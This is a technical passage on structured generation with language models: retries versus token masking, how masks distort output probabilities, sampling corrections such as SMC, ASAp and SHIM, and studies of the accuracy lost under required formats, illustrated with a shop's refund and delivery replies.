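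A program can also let the model write freely, validate the result and ask again if it is invalid. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) compared this method with the providers' own schema enforcement on the 9,558 schemas of JSONSchemaBench. Coverage here means the share of schemas for which the system produced a valid document.

| Model | Schema enforcement | First attempt without it | After up to five retries with feedback |
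|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 91% | 98% |

In the last column, the model received the validator's error messages before each new attempt. Retrying without them did almost as well overall, but feedback helped with difficult schemas. For GPT-5 nano with reasoning, feedback raised coverage from 91.7 to 95.5 percent on the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that the extra time is usually one to three seconds per schema.

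Most of the advantage appeared on the first attempt, so it came mainly from schemas that the providers' engines couldn't handle. On function signatures, which are simpler, enforcement reached 97.0 percent with GPT-5 nano and retries reached 98.8 percent. Lee and colleagues point out that real use may concentrate on schemas that masks handle well. Developers who design their own schemas can also avoid unsupported keywords, which the benchmark doesn't account for. Some of the gaps are also temporary. OpenAI now supports `minimum`, which Lee and colleagues list among the rules that a context-free grammar can't express, although even a simple pattern can express it for whole numbers.

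If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a valid output takes 1/p attempts on average, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For GPT-5 nano, p = 0.86 gives an average of 1.16 attempts. All six attempts would then fail in about 8 cases in a million, but in the experiment about 6 cases in 100 failed.

The formula is wrong here because the schemas differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.915 on 94 percent of the schemas and always fails on the rest. The first attempt then works in 86 percent of cases, as in the experiment, but unlimited retries would not raise the success rate above 94 percent. With a limit of six attempts, the model makes 1.39 attempts per schema on average, and about a quarter of all attempts go to schemas that never succeed. A shop should therefore set a limit and measure how many requests reach it.

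In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and validated 3,997 attempts with the Python library Pydantic, allowing up to three retries with the error message attached. About 76 percent of first attempts were valid. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 1.04 attempts per valid output, while Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 2.95 and accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures.

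The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in Markdown code-block markers. Removing them made only 48 percent of these outputs valid. Most of the others also had a text field that was too long, but the validator stopped at the markers and reported only those. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had the markers. Retries fixed 451, and the other 24 ran out of attempts because the same field was too long every time. Verma suggests removing the markers before validation so that the first retry can address any remaining errors, although he didn't test this.

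Retries are better if the engine can't enforce the schema and the shop can't simplify it, or if the same program has to work with several providers. They also suit rules that JSON Schema can't express, such as a rule that a refund must not exceed the price in the shop's records. A mask is better when a small model often makes formal errors, when the format was rare in the model's training data, or when a customer can't wait for a second attempt.

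The shop can also combine the two. It can have the provider enforce a simple schema with the three fields, then run a validator for the remaining rules and retry only when a reply breaks one of them. If 1 percent of replies do, retries add about 1,000 requests for every 100,000 replies.

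## Keeping the model's own preferences among valid outputs

A token mask makes every finished output valid, but it also changes how often each valid output appears. Suppose a status field in the shop's replies may contain only `on the way` or `delayed by customs`. For one parcel, the model gives "delayed" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "on" a probability of 0.3. After "delayed", it usually mentions the weather and gives "by customs" a probability of only 0.02. After "on", it gives "the way" a probability of 0.9.

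The mask allows both first words, so it doesn't change their probabilities, but it then forces the rest of the phrase. As a result, 70 percent of the replies blame customs. Without the mask, the model would have written that phrase only 1.4 percent of the time.

### The conditioned distribution

One way to get valid outputs without this effect is to let the model write freely and discard everything invalid. The frequencies among the remaining outputs follow the conditioned distribution:

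P(y | valid) = P(y) / Z

Here P(y) is the model's probability for the output y, and Z is the total probability of all valid outputs. Dividing the probability of each valid output by the same Z leaves the ratios between these probabilities unchanged. In the customs example, Z is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.284, so the conditioned distribution gives `delayed by customs` a probability of 0.014 / 0.284, or about 5 percent.

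*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small grammar that makes the difference easy to calculate. A valid string has five binary digits, and if it starts with 0 it must be 00000. The 17 valid strings are therefore 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Özgü and colleagues work out the probabilities for a model in which 0 and 1 are equally likely at every position.

| Valid string | Without a mask | Conditioned distribution | With a mask |
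|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |

Half of the masked outputs start with 0, and the mask then forces four more zeros.

Real models show the same effect. Park and colleagues asked a Mixtral model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. When they applied this grammar as a mask, only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1, because the grammar forced every output that started with 0 to become 00000.

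### What the mask does to each probability

At each step, the decoder divides the probability of every allowed token by the feasible mass, the total probability of the allowed tokens. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the feasible masses along the path to an output y, its probability under masking is

Q(y) = P(y) / (F₁ · F₂ · … · F_T)

For 00000, the feasible mass is 1 at the first digit and 1/2 at each of the other four. The product is 1/16, so Q is (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, every feasible mass is 1, so the probability stays at 1/32.

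A feasible mass is never above 1, so no valid output becomes less likely than it was without the mask. But the ratios between valid outputs change unless their products are equal. Writing F(y) for the product, we get

Q(y) / Q(y′) = P(y) / P(y′) · F(y′) / F(y)

The model gives 00000 and 10110 the same probability, but masking makes 00000 16 times as likely. Masking raises an output's probability most when it removes the most probability from invalid tokens along the way. These are often the outputs the model would have been least likely to complete without the mask.

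An output can still be rarer under Q than under the conditioned distribution, because Q(y) is Z / F(y) times its conditioned probability. In the binary example, Z is 17/32, so 00000 appears 8.5 times as often as it should, and each of the other valid strings appears about half as often as it should.

### The exact correction

To sample from the conditioned distribution one token at a time, the decoder has to multiply each token's probability by h, the chance that the model's own continuation after that token would be valid:

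p(v | prefix, valid) ∝ p(v | prefix) · h(prefix, v)

This is the formula for classifier guidance, with validity as the attribute. In the binary example, h is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1, so the corrected probabilities are 1/17 and 16/17. An ordinary mask in effect treats every nonzero h as 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is exact at a given step only if h is the same for all allowed tokens, and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and corrected distributions at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest.

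Calculating h means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Ctrl-G avoids this problem by using a simpler model. A checker can summarize a prefix in a few states, but the model's probabilities depend on the whole text, so two prefixes in the same state can have different values of h. Nie, Meng and colleagues prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) that for context-free grammars the calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean satisfiability problem, even if the model draws each token independently.

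The exact correction is practical when the list of permitted outputs is short, because the model can score every one. For the shop's status field, it scores two phrases. Nie and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and sets of up to 2,000 JSON documents. They measured total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of outputs. It is 0.44 in the binary example. For sets of 3 to 24 documents, the total variation between the distribution produced by masking and the conditioned distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, and scoring every document reduced it to zero.

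They also tried estimating h by looking one token ahead, using probabilities the decoder had already computed. With small artificial models, this reduced the distance from 0.42 to 0.36 for strings of matching brackets, but slightly increased it for three of four sets of JSON documents. Looking one token ahead can give a poor estimate when a single choice determines most of what follows.

### Sampling until the distribution is right

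Rejection sampling, which repeats unmasked generation until an output is valid, samples exactly from the conditioned distribution. It takes 1/Z attempts on average, or 1.9 in the binary example, but becomes impractical when valid outputs are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 matched their grammar, an average of 250 attempts per valid file.

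Rejection sampling can stop an attempt at the first forbidden token, but it must then restart from the beginning to preserve the model's relative preferences among valid outputs. If the decoder instead rejects only the last token and draws another, it samples from the same distribution as if it had masked the forbidden tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to avoid checking the whole vocabulary when a rule is slow to test.

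Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns from its earlier outputs. It starts like an ordinary mask, with an estimate of h = 1 for every allowed token. After each output, it lowers the estimates along that path to account for the probability that the mask removed. In the binary example, ASAp samples from the exact target distribution after producing 00000 once, because its estimate for a first digit of 0 is then 1/16. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates always converge to the true chances, but in some of their tests the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that progress can be this slow because ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a variant that redraws earlier tokens within the same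 output, and reports a distribution closer to the target than ASAp's.

The feasible masses can also serve as weights. In importance sampling, the decoder generates several masked outputs, gives each the weight F(y), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose five of ten binary strings are 00000, with a weight of 1/16 each, and the other five have a weight of 1. The chance of picking 00000 is (5/16) / (5/16 + 5) = 1/17. Because the split varies from batch to batch, the result is only approximate even when averaged over many batches, but it improves with more outputs per batch.

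Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search. The decoder extends several texts in parallel, multiplies each text's weight by the feasible mass at every step, and occasionally replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. It therefore spends less time finishing texts that it would probably discard. Loula and colleagues also multiply the weights by the results of slower tests, such as running partly written code. Lipkin and colleagues don't check every token, so they have to estimate the feasible mass. In the simplest version of their method, the program draws tokens until it has found two permitted ones. If it rejected n tokens,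 1/(n + 1) gives the feasible mass correctly on average.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain to improve an output in steps. The decoder generates one output with masking, then a second, and decides whether to switch to the second. If it generated the second from scratch, it switches with probability F(new) / F(old), or always if that ratio is above 1. In the binary example, it always switches from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but makes the reverse switch with a probability of only 1/16. Other versions keep the beginning of the old output and rewrite the rest.

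For the binary example, the chance of getting 00000 can be calculated exactly for each method. The conditioned distribution gives it 5.9 percent.

| Method | Outputs generated per result | Chance of 00000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 1 | 50% |
| Rejection sampling | 1.9 on average | 5.9% |
| Weighted choice from 2 masked outputs | 2 | 28% |
| Weighted choice from 10 masked outputs | 10 | 7.2% |
| Markov chain, 1 step | 2 | 27% |
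| Markov chain, 3 steps | 4 | 10% |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | 11 | 5.9% |

Rejection sampling does best here only because more than half of the model's strings are valid. With the SQLite grammar, ten steps of a Markov chain would take about 11 outputs, compared with 250 for rejection sampling.

### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods repeat their extra work for new requests. SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues developed, does this work once for each grammar. They generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record, for every token, the parser state, the lexer state and whether the finished output was valid. A small model learns to estimate h from these records. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this estimate. SHIM never allows a token that the mask forbids, so an inaccurate estimate can distort the distribution but can't produce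 invalid output.

They tested it on 14 grammars for short logical expressions over groups of bits. On average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the conditioned distribution was 4 to 5 times lower than with masking. The simpler of two versions, a logistic regression, did better than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. Its outputs were probably shorter, because it avoided choices that led to long forced endings. The other version, a small neural network, took 3.6 seconds.

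SHIM came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution on three of four database queries, but masking did better on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables. SHIM also needs valid outputs to train on, and these can be rare. Only 0.4 percent of unmasked outputs were valid for the SQLite files, or about four in every 1,000. A service whose grammar changes with each customer would also have to retrain SHIM each time.

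The table compares the methods with an ordinary mask, using published results where they exist.

| Method | Preparation for each grammar | Cost per output | Divergence from the conditioned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | None | 1/Z attempts | None |
| ASAp | None | 5.6 times the running time | About twice as high with a limit of 100 outputs |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | None | One generation per parallel text | Falls with more texts |
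| Markov chain, 10 steps | None | Up to 11 generations | 2.1 to 5.1 times lower |
| SHIM | 1,000 outputs and up to five minutes of training | At most 1.25 times the running time | 4 to 5 times lower |

The figures for ASAp and SHIM come from the same test, but those for the Markov chain come from another, with a different model and a different measure of divergence, so they don't show that SHIM is as accurate as a ten-step chain. In a separate comparison of speed alone, Özgü and colleagues found the Markov chain 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM per valid output.

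*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model itself to produce better valid outputs, whether or not these keep the original model's proportions. The model generates outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each one on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Afterwards the model uses ordinary greedy decoding with a mask, with no extra computation per output. Over three tasks, it scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained model. The model has to be trained again for each new grammar.

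### When the distortion matters

Masking causes little distortion if the model would nearly always write valid output without it. A valid output has probability P(y)/Z under the conditioned distribution and at least P(y) under masking, so masking can lower its probability by at most P(y)/Z − P(y). Over all valid outputs, these differences add up to 1 − Z. If 98 percent of unmasked outputs are valid, Z is 0.98, so masking can't change the probability of any group of outputs by more than two percentage points from its conditioned value.

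A low Z can also be harmless. For example, a model that normally puts Markdown markers around its JSON may have a feasible mass near zero at the first token. If every valid document has to begin with the same token, this low mass reduces all their products by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

The distortion matters most when a task depends on the proportions among many outputs, for example when a team generates test data or uses an answer's frequency to measure confidence. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. A fuzzer reached 28.3 percent of the branches in the program's code when it started from SQLite files generated with masking, and 33.7 percent when it started from files generated by a ten-step Markov chain. The version of the chain whose files reached the most branches wasn't the one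 closest to the conditioned distribution, so variety probably accounts for some of the benefit.

The same problem can affect a single reply. In the customs example, greedy decoding picks "delayed" because it is the more likely first word, so the reply always gives customs as the cause.

However, the conditioned distribution isn't always what the user wants. Nie and colleagues asked Qwen3 for strings of matching brackets up to 16 characters long. The model wrote valid non-empty strings so rarely that the empty string, which also counts as valid, had almost all of the conditioned probability. An exact correction would have returned the empty string nearly every time. When valid outputs are this rare, improving the prompt helps more than making the sampler more faithful.

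### Finding it in the logs

A decoder that computes a full mask can get the feasible mass by adding up the probabilities of the allowed tokens. The shop can record this mass at every step, generate a few hundred replies to the same prompt, and multiply the masses within each reply. In practice it should add their logarithms, because a long product can become too small for the computer to store. The mask has probably kept the ratios between these replies' probabilities if the products are all about the same, and has changed them if the products differ widely.

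The same logs can correct the counts. Suppose 70 of 100 replies say `delayed by customs`, with a product of 0.02 each, and 30 say `on the way`, with a product of 0.9 each. The weighted totals are 1.4 and 27, so the corrected share for customs is 5 percent. The average product, 0.284, estimates Z. Dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights gives 33, so these 100 replies are about as informative as 33 drawn from the conditioned distribution.

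These calculations describe the distribution used to measure the feasible mass. If the shop uses a temperature setting, it should measure the mass after applying the temperature and before applying the mask. Top-p sampling after the mask removes more tokens, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

A problem may also not appear in the logs. In the bracket test, the empty string had almost all of the conditioned probability, but masking produced it only about once in 19,000 outputs, so a few hundred replies would probably not have included it.

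The probability the model gives to valid tokens at each step shows where a text went wrong. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which no word may have more than five letters. The text "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" obeys the rule so far, but the model gives very little probability to any continuation the rule allows. A sudden drop like this usually comes from a choice made a few tokens earlier.

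If the drop always occurs in the same field, changing the prompt or schema may be enough. The shop can list the permitted statuses in the prompt, which makes the model more likely to complete them without being forced. Having the model return a number instead of a phrase can remove the distortion. If each number is a single token and the model is equally likely to stop after any of them, h is the same for all the options, so the mask preserves the ratios between their probabilities exactly.

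If a hosted service does not report the feasible mass, the shop can send the same prompt several hundred times with enforcement and several hundred times without, discard the invalid replies from the second group, and compare how often each status appears between the two groups.

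## Avoiding a loss of answer quality under a required format

A reply can be valid JSON and still contain a worse answer than the model would have given in ordinary text. Suppose a customer returns two mugs that cost 12.50 each, and the shop deducts 4.00 for postage. A model that writes freely can write out the arithmetic before it states the refund of 21.00. If the schema starts with a `refund` field, the model has to write the amount first. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how common such losses are and whether they come from the mask, the request for a format or the design of the schema.

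### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares free-text answers with JSON requested in the prompt and JSON produced in JSON mode. Both JSON versions were supposed to contain a reason and an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Last Letter, a task of joining the last letters of four names.

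| Model | GSM8K: free text | GSM8K: JSON requested | GSM8K: JSON mode | Last Letter: free text | Last Letter: JSON requested | Last Letter: JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

At least one of the near-zero scores for Last Letter is explained by the order of the output. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reason, so it answered without first working through the problem.

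Broken JSON explains part of the other losses. When Tam and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku for JSON, its GSM8K score fell from 86.5 to 23.4 percent, and 60 percent of its outputs couldn't be parsed. Parsing failures don't explain Llama's 42-point drop in accuracy on Last Letter, where only 0.15 percent of the outputs failed to parse.

Formats helped with classification. When Gemini had to diagnose patients from a list of 49 diseases, it was right 42 percent of the time in free text and 85 percent in JSON mode. On the reasoning tasks, most models did about as well as in free text if they first answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the required format in a second step.

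### The objection about prompts

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of dottxt, the developer of Outlines. He objected that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" without naming one, and did not mention JSON or the fields.

Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the format with an example, then ran Llama 3 8B with and without a mask. With the mask, accuracy rose from 77 to 78 percent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 percent on Last Letter, and from 41 to 44 percent on Shuffled Objects, which asks where things are after a series of swaps. These differences are small, since four points on Last Letter's 150 test questions is six questions. The company has a commercial interest in the result.

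He also criticized using a second language model to find the answers in free text. On one set of recorded Llama outputs, a strict pattern counted 35 percent as correct, the second model 57 percent, and a few looser patterns 61 percent. The measured loss of quality therefore depends partly on how strict the scoring is.

On GSM8K and Last Letter, however, Kurt's prompt asked for JSON even in the runs without a mask, so his comparison measures the effect of the mask but not any loss from asking for JSON. Dylan Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and used a plain-text prompt for the runs without a mask. For Llama 3 8B, the runs with and without a mask still scored about the same.

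GPT-4o mini also did about equally well in free text and with an enforced schema on GSM8K and Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, it scored 95.1 percent in free text and 89.8 percent with the schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7 and 65.9 percent. Without examples, two looser ways of getting JSON from the same model scored lower than the enforced schema, at 79.7 and 81.7 percent, so the strict mask was probably not the main cause of the drop.

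### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and of applying a mask separately. Each model answered the same questions in free text, with a request for a format, and with the same request plus a mask. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats. They counted a right answer as correct even if its format was wrong.

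| Condition | Valid format (%) | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5 |
| Format requested | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2 | 55.7 |

These figures are averages over several versions of the prompt. Describing the format in more detail didn't remove the loss. With the fullest version, which included the grammar and examples, the request lowered the score by 3.9 points and the mask by 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant loss, and in 36 of those 39 the request alone caused a significant loss.

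A possible reason for the loss of quality is that models show less working in a required format. In 71 percent of cases, the formatted output was shorter than the free-form output. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made the output much shorter or much longer.

Lee and colleagues also found that their first scoring method had exaggerated the loss. The average loss in mathematics was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers, but 6.6 when a language model judged whether each answer was equivalent to the correct one. The program had missed many correct answers written in unfamiliar markup.

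Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no answer quality when the prompt asked for a format and no mask enforced it. Their average scores rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points, mostly because they did better on the logic puzzles, while the older GPT-5 nano's fell by 5.2 points. All four models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones have come out since.

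GPT-5.4 nano was the one exception under masking, losing 15.9 points on average and 59 points on mathematics in XML. In the answer field it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. With a JSON mask, its scores stayed within five points of its free-text scores. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on JSON, so a team using a model like this should avoid rarer formats or test them first.

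### Drafting freely first

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, attribute the loss of quality to the mask instead. A model would usually begin its answer to a mathematics question with a word like "Ok" or "The". A JSON mask forces it to begin with a brace, which it may have given a probability close to zero. The model then has to continue from a beginning it would hardly ever have written, and they argue that this pushes it toward wrong answers.

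Their method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, has two steps:

1. The model answers the question in free text, with no mask.
2. The same model or a smaller one reads the question and this draft, then writes the final document under a mask.

After reading the draft, the model is more likely to choose the required braces and field names by itself. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average feasible mass on a set of competition problems rose from 0.46 to 0.82. The share of GSM8K answers that were both correct and in valid JSON rose from 15.2 to 39.0 percent, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it rose from 86.4 to 95.2 percent. Over six models and four tasks, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.

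The second step can also introduce errors. Across four models, it kept 73 to 84 percent of the drafts' correct answers and corrected at most 3.3 percent of the wrong ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it increased the total time for 500 problems by 13 percent. That test processed many problems together, so a single user might notice a longer delay.

### Why the estimates of the mask's effect differ

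Reddy and colleagues also measured the effects of the request and the mask separately, using 500 competition problems and a schema with a list of steps before the answer. On average across their six models, the request lowered scores by 3.1 points, close to the 3.9 that Lee and colleagues found. But the mask lowered scores by another 19.7 points, compared with 1.6 in Lee and colleagues' study.

The choice of task and format explains a little of this. For JSON and competition mathematics alone, the results from Lee and colleagues show that the mask cost about four points. The scoring may explain more. Reddy and colleagues report two measures for their 7-billion-parameter model:

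| Condition | Right answer in any form (%) | Right answer in valid JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.4 | – |
| JSON requested | 71.2 | 40.4 |
| JSON requested and enforced | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The mask lowers the score by almost 28 points on the first measure and raises it by about three on the second. The two figures for requested JSON come from separate experiments, but if the prompts were essentially the same, about 31 percent of the outputs had a right answer without valid JSON. The model may often have solved the problem in its usual way instead of using the requested format. The mask made it work inside the JSON document, where it did worse.

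This can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also accepted right answers in any form. Almost half of their outputs without a mask had the wrong format, yet accuracy fell even before they applied the mask. Their models were newer, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Together, the two results suggest that either the request for a format or the mask can lower answer quality, depending on whether the model would have followed the request without the mask.

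### Grammars with no room for reasoning

In one example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that had only an `answer` field. Under the mask, the model answered 27, which is the intermediate value 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x. Low feasible mass may have contributed to the mistake, but the schema also left no space to finish the calculation.

According to Lee and colleagues, *CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a grammar with finitely many outputs and no room for reasoning limits a model to problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is.

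The reason is that a language model performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token it writes. If it has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, it gets only that many steps, even for a very long calculation. Each token of working it writes before the answer adds another round of processing and a place to store an intermediate result. A grammar that includes a text field of unlimited length before the answer lets the model write out this working, so the theorem doesn't apply to JSON in general.

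CRANE alternates between free reasoning and masked output. Reddy and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the required structure starts with the first token, as in a call to another program. The model then has to reason in a separate draft or inside the structure.

### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking the final answer can't reduce accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. The proof uses the fact that masking never makes a permitted output less likely. With F again standing for the product of the feasible masses, a mask that permits the right answer gives

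P(right answer with the mask) = P(right answer without it) / F ≥ P(right answer without it)

Masking raises the probability of a right answer in the required format if it removes any other tokens the model might have chosen along the way. Under greedy decoding, a model that would have written the right answer in that format without a mask will also write it with one, because each token of the answer was already the most likely and the mask removes only other tokens.

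The proof is correct, but it depends on Nguyen and colleagues' definition of a right answer, which excludes any answer in the wrong format. The shop's refund example, which uses invented probabilities, shows how much this definition matters. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and the mask permits only a whole number.

| Final answer | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `21` | 0.3 | 0.5 |
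| `25` | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "The refund is 21" | 0.4 | 0 |

The mask raises the share of answers that are both right and in the required form from 30 to 50 percent, as the theorem predicts, but it lowers the share that are right in any form from 70 to 50 percent. The mask therefore helps if the shop's software can read only a bare number, but it would make the results worse if the shop could extract the number from a sentence.

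The way an experiment scores format errors can exaggerate the benefit of a mask. Gemma 2 9B scored 0 percent on GSM8K when only the prompt asked for JSON, and 86.7 percent when a mask enforced it. Better arithmetic can't explain the whole gap. Only 0.2 percent of the unmasked outputs passed the parser, and the scoring rejected even correct JSON if it was inside Markdown code markers.

The proof also assumes the reasoning is already finished. If the model reasons inside the JSON document, the mask can change the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could improve or worsen the answers. In their tests, free reasoning followed by a masked answer usually did better than reasoning in a masked JSON field. On GSM8K, the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored 75.8 percent with free reasoning and 63.4 percent with reasoning inside JSON, while Qwen3.5 9B scored 93.9 and 91.9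 percent. Exceptions included Qwen3 8B on Last Letter, which scored 76.4 percent with free reasoning and 79.6 percent inside JSON.

Finally, the mask has to permit the right answer. A mask for whole numbers makes every refund of 12.50 impossible.

### Gains from excluding impossible answers

A mask can enforce a format and also exclude answers that the task rules out in advance. In Last Letter, the answer to a question with four names always has four letters. Nguyen and colleagues compared a mask that enforced only the format with one that also enforced this length. After free reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 percent both without a mask and with the format-only mask, and 71.0 percent with the mask that also enforced length. This gain of 17.4 points was the largest in their tests.

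Some of the gains came from real corrections. In one case, the model listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". With the mask, it couldn't stop after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". Other gains were only in presentation, such as "hene" instead of "h e n e", which a tolerant reader would also have accepted.

Restricting the answer doesn't always help. Reddy and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.6 to 63.0 percent when they changed the answer field from a string to an integer. The drop may be closer to ten points, because their main results list 73.2 percent for this model with a string and 81.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had to write its reasoning in the same document as its restricted answer, whereas Llama had reasoned freely before giving one.

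If the shop limits the `product` field to items from the customer's order, it should also allow a value such as `none`, because otherwise the mask excludes the right answer for messages about something else.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried constraining the reasoning by making it start with "Let's think step by step". On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, this raised three models' scores by 1 to 2.4 points but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's from 62.2 to 55.6 percent. It is harder to know in advance which reasoning to exclude than which answers to exclude.

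### What to do in practice

The accounts conflict over how much harm a mask does, but they largely agree on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it has to follow the format. It can do this in three ways:

- **Thinking before the reply.** Many current models can write hidden reasoning first, and the mask then applies only to the visible reply. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened 11.
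- **Two calls.** The model answers in free text, and a second call converts the answer under a mask. This improved 42 combinations and worsened 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.
- **A switch within one reply.** The model reasons freely until it is about to end, and the engine then turns on the mask for a short final answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

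None of these methods always preserves answer quality. Reddy and colleagues tested a small reasoning model that scored 63.2 percent without a mask and only 51.2 percent when they applied the mask to just the final answer. When a second model converted its draft to the required format, the score was 62.6 percent. For long pieces of writing, Lee and colleagues found that having the model think didn't prevent the loss of quality and sometimes made it worse, while a second model call recovered part of it.

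If everything has to be in one document, the reasoning field should come before the answer:

```json
{"working": "2 × 12.50 = 25.00; 25.00 − 4.00 = 21.00", "refund": 21.00}
```

The shop should make both fields required, because a provider that writes required fields first would put an optional `working` field after the refund. It should also allow enough space for the calculation and check the order of the fields in actual replies. The software can remove the `working` field before showing the reply to the customer.

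The prompt should describe the format even if a mask enforces it. Otherwise, the model may give needlessly low probability to output that the mask allows. Lee and colleagues excluded masking without a format description in the prompt because it produced incoherent text. An example in the prompt also helps if it matches the schema exactly, including the order of the fields. Kurt checks for a match by running the schema's pattern over the prompt before generating anything.

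Whether any of this is necessary depends on the model and the task, so the shop should test it on a few hundred of its own messages. It can run each message three ways: in free text, with the format requested, and with the format requested and enforced. For each version, it should count all the right answers, whatever their form, and then count those its software can read. If the first count is lower when the format is requested than in free text, the prompt or schema is probably the cause. If it falls further when the format is enforced, the mask is probably responsible for the additional drop.

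Because all versions answer the same messages, the shop needs to look only at those where the result changed. If 20 answers are right only in free text and 10 only in the required format, the difference could still be chance. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if both versions were equally good. If the test finds no loss large enough to matter, a single call with a mask is simpler and cheaper than a separate draft.

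## Checking meaning and truth separately from form

A reply can have the right format and still give the customer the wrong delivery date, even if the model had room to reason. A mask can exclude some wrong values, but only where the checker has the data needed to detect them.

### What a mask can depend on

The checker computes each mask using only the prefix and any data the shop has loaded into it, such as the stock list. If D is that data, the permitted outputs are the texts y that pass some test R(y, D).

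Suppose two customers ask when their parcels will arrive. One parcel is due on 9 December and the other on 11 December. If the model has written the same prefix in both replies, any checker that has only the stock list will return the same mask for both. A mask that allows both dates lets the model write the wrong one, and a mask that allows only one date excludes the right answer for the other customer.

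If the shop also loads its order records, the checker can allow only the recorded date. The reply will then match the record, but the record may be out of date.

A rule that works from the words alone also can't always determine what a customer wants. "A coffee and a tea with milk" can mean milk in one drink or in both. Two customers may send these same words and want different things, so someone has to ask them which they meant.

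### How far encoded rules reach

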